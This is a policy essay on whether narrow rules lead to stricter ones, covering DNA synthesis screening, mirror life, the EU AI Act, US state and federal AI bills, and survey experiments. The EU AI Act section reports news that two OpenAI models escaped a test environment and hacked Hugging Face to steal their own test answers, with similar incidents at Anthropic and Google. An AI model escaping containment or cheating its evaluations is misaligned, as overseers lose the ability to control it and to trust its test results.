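In 2024, 230 organisations were registered to hold select agents, of which 36% were universities and 17% were companies. All must pay for security and paperwork, and some face further requirements. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes stricter programmes that government agencies, including the Department of Defense, added on their own.

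The best evidence on the laws' effects comes from Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who in 2010 compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. After 2002, more scientists published on both germs and more institutions worked together. But each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers, which suggested that the research had become two to five times as expensive. Scientists who studied anthrax or Ebola also left the field faster than those who studied a bacterium that was not on the list.

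Some of the extra cost may have had little to do with the rules. Biodefence funding rose sharply after 2001, and part of it paid for things that produce few papers, such as new buildings. The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody knows how many thefts or attacks the rules prevented.

### Checking DNA orders

Controls on stored germs assume that anyone who wants a germ must get it from an existing stock. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed that this was not always true by building poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA they had bought. The result did not surprise specialists, but it made clear that any system of control would have to include the companies that sell DNA.

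A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. To screen the order, the company's software compares the sequence with a database of known ones. If the closest match is a dangerous germ or toxin, an expert reviews the order. The company also checks who the customer is and may ask what the DNA is for. It can then fill the order, refuse it or contact the FBI. Telling dangerous sequences from harmless ones is hard because related organisms share many genes, and every false alarm takes up an expert's time.

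Companies began doing this voluntarily, partly because they feared bad regulation. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe a 2004 law that made it a crime to create smallpox without permission. The law's definition of smallpox was so broad that it arguably included the virus used in the vaccine, and companies worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. In 2006 seven of them formed an association to agree on security practices and lobby for more sensible rules, which they wanted in place before anything went wrong. That summer a reporter from the *Guardian* had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

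The government's biosecurity advisers recommended mandatory screening standards that December. They also proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that complied. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no regulator to enforce it. They published it in 2010.

The guidance told companies to look for DNA from germs and toxins on the select agent list or the list of controlled exports. Commenters asked for something broader, but the health department refused for sensible reasons. Both lists already had legal force, so companies would not have to decide for themselves what was dangerous. Restricting the DNA of a germ that anyone could legally buy whole also seemed illogical. And a National Academies study had just concluded that scientists could not reliably tell from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

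The select agent list therefore made DNA screening much easier to start. The list's gaps also became gaps in screening, because the guidance gave companies no further instructions about dangerous DNA from unlisted organisms. Some companies did more than the government asked, and by 2017 their main consortium was using a database that drew on several countries' lists.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

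A 2015 review found that most suppliers were following the guidance and repeated the idea of using federal grants to encourage the rest. The government adopted that idea in 2024, eighteen years after its advisers proposed it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the government's two-stage plan. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the plan, in the same order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement was due in 90 days and arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

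| Policy | Who must follow it | Shortest sequence covered | What suppliers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody, as it was voluntary | 200 letters of genetic code | DNA from select agents and controlled exports |
| 2024 framework, stage one (planned for April 2025) | Researchers with federal money | 200 letters | The same two lists |
| 2024 framework, stage two (planned for October 2026) | Researchers with federal money | 50 letters | Also other sequences known to make organisms harmful |
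| 2026 policy (in full force from October 2027) | Recipients of federal life-science funding | 50 letters | Sequences of concern chosen by a federal standards agency |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy requires federal grantees to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, which must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

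Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back machines already in use but does not require it.

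The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories may still buy from any supplier, a gap familiar from the history of genetic engineering. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to cover these laboratories too. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many private orders will probably be screened anyway, since a supplier that screens for universities may find it simpler to screen everyone. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

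Bipartisan bills would extend screening to the whole American market, and major DNA companies have endorsed such legislation. Like DuPont in 1986, these companies already bear a cost that some competitors avoid, so a rule for everyone would help them. Congress had passed neither of the two main bills by mid-November, and NTI hopes the new Congress will combine them in early 2027.

Britain published similar guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that a European Union law proposed in December 2025 would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. If it does, the EU will have a broader rule than the United States, where screening began.

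Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still have a large effect abroad, because American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers want their business. So far, though, few suppliers visibly screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without announcing it, but a customer or regulator couldn't easily tell.

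Newly designed sequences can also be dangerous even if they differ from every listed one. Regulators are therefore trying to judge DNA by what it does as well as by which organism it came from. The government's advisers wanted to explore this idea in 2006. It is more realistic now, although scientists are still working out how to do it reliably.

### Mirror life: a danger on no list

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses mostly one form of each. For example, natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists can make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror organism.

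In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread widely through people, animals and plants. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the scientists recommended a moratorium. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. They thought that building one would take at least another decade.

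After the warning, scientists discussed the danger at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes continuing efforts to ban or heavily restrict the research, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible method of detection. It is less clear what the restrictions should cover, because individual mirror molecules are not alive and could make useful drugs. The body's enzymes do not easily break down these molecules, so a single dose might last longer.

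Existing rules cover mirror life unevenly. The select agent list does not include it. DNA screening would not help much, because it looks for the sequences of known germs and toxins, while the danger of a mirror bacterium would come from the handedness of its molecules. The Biological Weapons Convention would not stop a peaceful experiment that went wrong.

The American funding policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms because it uses a general definition instead of a list. Here the rules did expand to cover a danger that hardly anyone had discussed two years earlier. But a company could still fund such work with its own money.

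Officials could probably close part of that gap by adding mirror organisms to the select agent list. The entry for SARS hybrids shows that they can define an agent by how people make it. An entry for mirror bacteria would place almost no burden on researchers today, since no laboratory has any to register, and it would bind private companies as well as universities. But the list controls possession of a finished organism, so a laboratory could legally do years of preparatory work before it needed permission.

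For now, the scientists' own restraint covers more of this early work than any list does, and it applies across borders. It probably works, much as the pause before Asilomar did, because few laboratories have the necessary skills and their leaders know one another. It will become less dependable as the techniques spread, because anyone can ignore a voluntary moratorium.

A new law could cover both privately funded work and the preparatory steps, but Congress may not pass one until after an incident. It acted within about a year of the plague order and within weeks of the first anthrax deaths. After twenty years of warnings about synthetic DNA, but no attack that used it, Congress has still not required companies to screen their orders. A law passed after a disaster could come too late for mirror life, because nobody knows how to contain a mirror bacterium once it has escaped.

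## Artificial intelligence: which rules came first and what followed

The oldest of the main laws on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, so they are too young to show how a regime develops over decades. But the order in which legislators acted is already clear, and it often differs from the order the stepping-stone strategy assumes. Some rules on extreme risks came before rules on present harms, or took effect sooner.

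### A European law about uses

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses. The Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses credit. Spam filters faced almost no new rules. People who supported the draft because they worried about extreme risks were therefore also supporting narrower rules, such as those on hiring software.

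The draft borrowed its structure from product safety law, and the final Act kept much of it. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe the result as a hybrid that mostly covers product safety and standards, with some protection for fundamental rights. The product safety approach works well for a product with one purpose, such as a lift, because a regulator can list what might go wrong with it. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, so it fitted none of the draft's categories.

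Campaigners noticed the gap early. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, raised it with other groups in a public consultation in August 2021. (Risto Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the later provisions, so this is an insider's account.)

The first official response came in November 2021, when Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among national governments, proposed a new article on general-purpose AI that would make the gap explicit. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains that the article left such systems out of the law unless somebody used them for a high-risk purpose. Some people concerned about the long-term future were still pleased, including a contributor to *How do they define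 general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, who welcomed that regulation of general AI was being considered at all.

France took over the presidency of the EU Council in 2022 and pushed for separate treatment of general-purpose AI. By 6 December 2022, EU governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose AI should have some duties. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier, so the chatbot is very unlikely to have inspired that text.

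ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, changed the rules that followed. In June the European Parliament proposed a much fuller set of rules for the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models. A Council of the EU paper (2023) shows that the issue was still unresolved when negotiators began their final round. They settled it on 8 December 2023, after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours. The deal introduced a new category, "systemic risk". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the lobbying that preceded it as some of the heaviest of the negotiations.

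### What the added chapter requires

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of significant harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely because many other products depend on the model. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency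 requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control among these risks. The Act began with uses such as CV-sorting software and now also covers most of people's concerns about advanced AI.

Legislators left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which nearly a thousand people and organisations helped to draft. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code can change without a new law, and the Commission can update the 10²⁵ threshold, both of which should reduce lock-in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the power to update the threshold as a good model, because better methods keep reducing the computing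 power that a capable model needs.

The definition still leaves things out. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a model that designs proteins. The Commission's guidelines apply to models that produce language or certain other kinds of output, so it is unclear whether they cover a specialised biology model, even a very capable one. The paper points out that the Commission could fix this alone, because the guidelines are not binding law.

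### Did the narrow draft help?

The AI Act was easier to expand because it was still being negotiated when ChatGPT made general-purpose AI politically urgent, so members of the European Parliament could add rules to the existing bill. The Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. A separate bill begun in 2023 and moving at the same speed would have been ready in 2026, by which time European leaders were calling for lighter regulation.

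However, hardly any of this help came from the draft being narrow, and a broader draft would have provided the same opportunity. No agency had enforced the hiring rules by 2023, so there were no experienced inspectors, compliance data or tested legal powers to reuse.

The draft did start the discussion. Consultation on it revealed the gap fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, and governments had agreed on some duties before they could have reacted to the chatbot. But those duties were mainly meant to make general-purpose systems safe for high-risk uses, and the category of systemic risk came later. Without ChatGPT, Europe would most likely still have had some rules on general-purpose AI, but they would have been weaker and covered catastrophic risks much less.

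The campaigners asked legislators to change the first law before it passed. The stepping-stone strategy would have been to support a rule on hiring software and hope for a second law.

### The additions overtake the original

Since then the narrow part of the Act has fallen behind schedule. Companies were supposed to show compliance with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, records that the first standard appeared only that month. In June 2026 the Parliament and the national governments approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that moved several dates.

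| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | Not in the 2024 Act | December 2026 |

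The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements under the existing machinery law (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the high-risk rules are too demanding and criticizes the changes for only buying time.

As a result, the EU is enforcing its rules on loss of control more than a year before its rules on hiring software, so the loss-of-control rules cannot have depended on experience with enforcing the hiring rules. The AI Office, which the Act created within the Commission, can now demand information from model providers, test their models, order models off the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It has more than 125 staff.

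The original draft followed product safety law, which mostly applies when a company puts something on the market, and the Act still exempts research, development and testing. The Next Web reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own test. Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell as saying that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing with rogue agent escapes". Scannell thinks the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing.

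A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Andrš (2026) similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release to the public. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

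The official's interpretation seems reasonable for Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. It would be much harder to apply to an escape that harmed nobody in Europe, or to a model that behaved dangerously but did not escape. This looks like lock-in from the 2021 draft. Legislators added a chapter about extreme risks to a law about products, and a dangerous model can cause harm before it becomes a product.

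So far the AI Office has only asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to move on to testing, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter warns that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check those declarations.

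### Two kinds of American state law

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so states have made most of the rules. Some of their laws address present harms and others address catastrophe.

| Date | Law | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination in decisions on jobs, loans and housing | Signed, then postponed before it took effect |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Catastrophe | Vetoed |
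| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Catastrophe | In force since January 2026 |
| October 2025 | California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Colorado's law, as signed, required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in important decisions about people. California's law on companion chatbots followed reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with AI. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break.

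SB 1047 addressed a different kind of harm, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, to hire outside auditors, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm.

The laws on catastrophic AI risks do not seem to have grown out of the laws on present harms. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Colorado's governor signed the discrimination law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before the chatbot law. Some narrow rules are older, such as a 2019 Illinois law on AI analysis of video job interviews and New York City's 2021 requirement to audit hiring software for bias, but the later laws on catastrophic risks took little or nothing from them. SB 53 covers companies based on their revenue and the computing power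 they use for training, not on how customers use their models. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, which had no part in enforcing discrimination law.

The narrow approach gave Newsom an argument against SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. His office also pointed to more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous month, on matters such as faked images and labels for AI-generated content. Critics of the stepping-stone strategy fear something close to this, that politicians will cite small laws while rejecting a large one. But the episode is weak evidence that the small laws caused the veto, because much of the technology industry and several prominent Democrats in Congress had also lobbied against SB 1047.

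### Did SB 53 lead to stricter laws?

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed that bill, he asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements and its ban on releasing dangerous models. The sequence therefore began with a weaker bill replacing a stronger one on the same risk.

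New York's RAISE Act goes further than SB 53 in some ways, but it is weaker than the bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. The earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to California's law and cut that maximum to $1 million. Her office presented the result as building on California's framework. So SB 53 helped New York enact a law, but it also gave the governor a milder model to follow.

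Illinois is a better example of strengthening. Its law resembles California's but also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state had done. Starting from a text that companies were already following in California probably made it easier for legislators to add this requirement. Illinois thereby restored a provision that California had proposed in SB 1047 in 2024 but lost.

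All of this is strengthening, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 dealt with catastrophe from the beginning. Their spread supports the case for weak rules about the right danger, much as the Montreal Protocol does, but it is very little evidence of whether a law on chatbots or hiring leads to a law on catastrophe.

### The fight over state laws

Laws on present harms may have helped less directly, by giving more people a reason to defend the states' right to regulate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium threatened laws on present harms as well as the bills on catastrophic risk then before the California and New York legislatures. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

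A turning point came when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise on the moratorium. Her main concerns were children's safety online and AI imitation of musicians' voices, which Tennessee had already passed a law to protect. Many state officials from both parties also opposed the moratorium. SB 53 became law three months later. This episode is some of the best evidence for Tokson and colleagues' claim that work on one kind of AI risk can help with another, although the help came from people defending narrow laws, not from anything the laws had achieved.

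Narrow rules can also hinder rules on extreme risks. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them. Its main example of a bad state law was Colorado's AI discrimination law, which the order said might force AI models to produce false results. The backlash against that law could therefore have weakened state laws on catastrophic risks as well.

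### Congress in late 2026

The first serious federal bill on catastrophic AI risks that year followed the states' pattern. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require large developers to publish how they manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. As with chemicals before 2016, differing state laws gave industry and Republicans a reason to want a federal law.

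In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards (ARI 2026). They also told Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The signatories included organisations that campaign mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, and others better known for work on families and consumers, such as Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports. The family and consumer groups had joined a campaign about catastrophe, as supporters of a broad coalition hope, but the incidents may have persuaded them without any help from earlier laws.

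The incidents also test Amodei's argument that disclosure laws would reveal when stricter rules were needed, and the evidence is mixed. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported incidents publicly. Legal duties may have made them more willing to do so, but nobody has shown that any of the incidents became public because of SB 53. The groups behind the September letter complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control in unreleased models.

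Congress moved slowly at first. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report fear among Democrats that Republicans would rush through their own bill after the November elections. The Democrats won both chambers, and proposals became stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December.

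| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models cause to outsiders |

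All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Seventeen months earlier, senators had been debating whether states could regulate AI at all.

None of the three is law, and any of them would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If one passes, the state laws will have provided a template for its audits and incident reports, but the proposed powers to block or license models go well beyond what California, New York or Illinois requires. Those additions are more likely a result of the elections and the summer's escapes.

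The administration has also acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the administration's existing approach. They also report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can change such demands quickly, so they are less durable than a statute.

### Britain drops the present harms

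The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its early work covered both dangerous capabilities and harms to society, such as bias, but its focus later narrowed. The institute is not a regulator and cannot force companies to do anything, so it relies on developers to give it access to their models.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious security risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the interior ministry on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

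The institute kept most of its work on extreme risks, although critics took the change as a retreat from safety. It still studies whether models can help people make weapons or attack computer systems, whether they might escape human control, and how well developers' safeguards work. It also funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It gave up work on some of the present harms that the stepping-stone strategy treats as the easier place to start. For a government that wanted better relations with the Trump administration, discrimination had become a more awkward subject than biological weapons.

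### Borrowing from nuclear history

Many people have looked to older technologies, especially nuclear weapons, for lessons on AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. Some study the 1940s, when scientists foresaw the bomb and governments briefly considered giving control of atomic energy to an international body. Others adapt deterrence theory, propose an "IAEA for AI", or take ideas about safety rules and liability from nuclear power stations.

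A common objection to comparing AI with nuclear technology is that AI is a general technology with thousands of uses, not a weapon. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than institutions can, and countries have no shared horror like Hiroshima to bring them together. Critics also point out that the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its rules.

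The most serious objection to copying nuclear safeguards is that inspectors could not account for AI models as they do for plutonium. A thief who copies a trained model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Many researchers therefore propose to control the specialised chips used for training, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the most extensive controls, a "pause button" that would combine a register of chips, limits built into the hardware and licences for large training runs. They cite the regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and a limit on training does nothing about a dangerous model that has already leaked.

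Hatz replies that an analogy between nuclear technology and AI can be useful even where the two differ. It can provide concepts, show what to avoid and make ambitious ideas seem less strange. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international nuclear control partly because it appeared to protect America's lead, and the same could happen to an AI treaty drafted by whichever country is ahead. This defence is convincing when the analogy is used to warn of such problems, but weaker when it is used as a model for new rules. Hatz also accepts that there is only one nuclear history, which nobody can rerun, and that AI may change so quickly that researchers are always studying the wrong period.

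Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. None is a perfect match, and the best model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires scarce physical resources, the nuclear model may fit. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, rules like those for genetic engineering may suit it better. However, American rules on genetic engineering depend on research grants, and the leading AI developers are private companies that can do without such grants.

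## Do small measures weaken public support for large ones?

Researchers can offer a small measure to a random half of the people in a survey and test whether that makes them more or less willing to accept a large one. History doesn't allow this comparison. We can't observe, for example, whether Americans would have stayed worried about nuclear war if there had been no test ban in the 1960s. The experiments test one link in the stepping-stone argument, the effect of a first step on public support for the next. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate policy, and their results conflict.

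### Small requests and larger ones

Since 1966, psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request affects people's willingness to agree to a larger one. That year, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Almost half agreed when the first request was about a different subject, keeping California beautiful. That result is encouraging for the stepping-stone strategy, which also needs support to carry over from one problem to another.

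Later studies found this foot-in-the-door effect to be weaker. The mixed results that Michael Dickens cited came from a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from the following year, found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving a small request first and agreeing to the larger one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the larger request, that would mean about 58% of those who had first received a small request agreed, compared with 42% of the rest. The effect also required a cause that benefits other people. The delay between the requests made no difference, but in such experiments it is usually days or weeks, not years.

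The same meta-analysis found a similar effect, 0.15, for the opposite tactic of asking for too much, being refused and then asking for less. California's legislators did something like this when they followed SB 1047 with SB 53. But in the experiments the tactic worked only if the second request came soon after the first, and the two bills were a year apart.

*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) suggests that the results are uneven because a small request can set off several psychological processes at once, some with opposing effects. People who agree may start to see themselves as helpful and want to act consistently, but they may also feel pressured and refuse the next request to assert their independence.

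The comparison with legislation is loose in any case, because the householder has personally done something for the cause and a voter who hears about a new law usually hasn't. That voter may conclude that the government has dealt with the problem.

### A painless alternative to a carbon tax

Six American experiments from 2019 tested something closer to that situation. Participants imagined that they were policymakers and considered a carbon tax, usually of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject it. Others could also choose a nudge, a policy that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge would have electricity companies sign customers up for renewable energy unless they opted out. Participants could support both policies, so adding the nudge did not have to reduce support for the tax.

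| Participants and comparison | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about it first | Support for the tax with the nudge also available, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online participants, with the costs emphasised | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online participants, with the costs emphasised and a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
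| 409 online participants, changing only the order of the questions | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, changing only the order | 76% | 59% |

The two drops of eight or nine points could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so a dislike of passing two policies does not fully explain the pattern.

The pensions result matters most for AI. A small measure reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. This suggests that a weak rule on catastrophic AI risk might reduce support for a strong one more than a narrow rule on hiring software would, because few people would think that fair hiring prevents a catastrophe. But if voters think of rules on hiring software and catastrophic risk as "regulating AI", the hiring rule might have the same effect. The climate experiments cannot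 show how the public groups these risks.

Participants generally rated the nudge about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, asking about the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70% to 60%. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72%. Pointing out that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout, even when participants were told how little it would achieve.

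*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly advises stating how effective a small action really is and presenting it as a step towards a larger goal. Someone endorsing a modest AI bill could likewise say which dangers it doesn't cover.

People can also become less supportive of a policy after thinking about their own efforts. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan, where the government had encouraged everyone to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Half of the surveys included a checklist where people marked what they had done to save energy. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that people who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

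Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action. A list with only one very easy action had no clear effect. Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), attributes the loss of support to people thinking that enough progress had been made. Tests of another explanation, that people felt morally good and so entitled to refuse support, were inconclusive.

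### Why other studies find no harm

In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in other countries and did not find it. They asked 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students to rate ten climate measures. One group saw eight personal measures, such as lifestyle changes, and two government policies. Another saw the reverse, and a third saw five of each. In a second experiment, 624 Australians from the general population saw only personal measures, saw only government policies, or took a science quiz. Neither experiment changed how much people supported government climate policies or thought that society needed major change.

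One possible reason is that reading about lifestyle changes does not make people feel they have done their share. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest other reasons, including differences in country and task. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,800 participants. People who had learned about measures aimed at individuals were more likely to propose such measures themselves and to hold individuals responsible. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that campaigns for systemic reform. Ghasemi and colleagues think that asking people to invent policies may have prompted them to copy what they had just read. That could explain the proposals, but it is less obvious why it would affect the donations.

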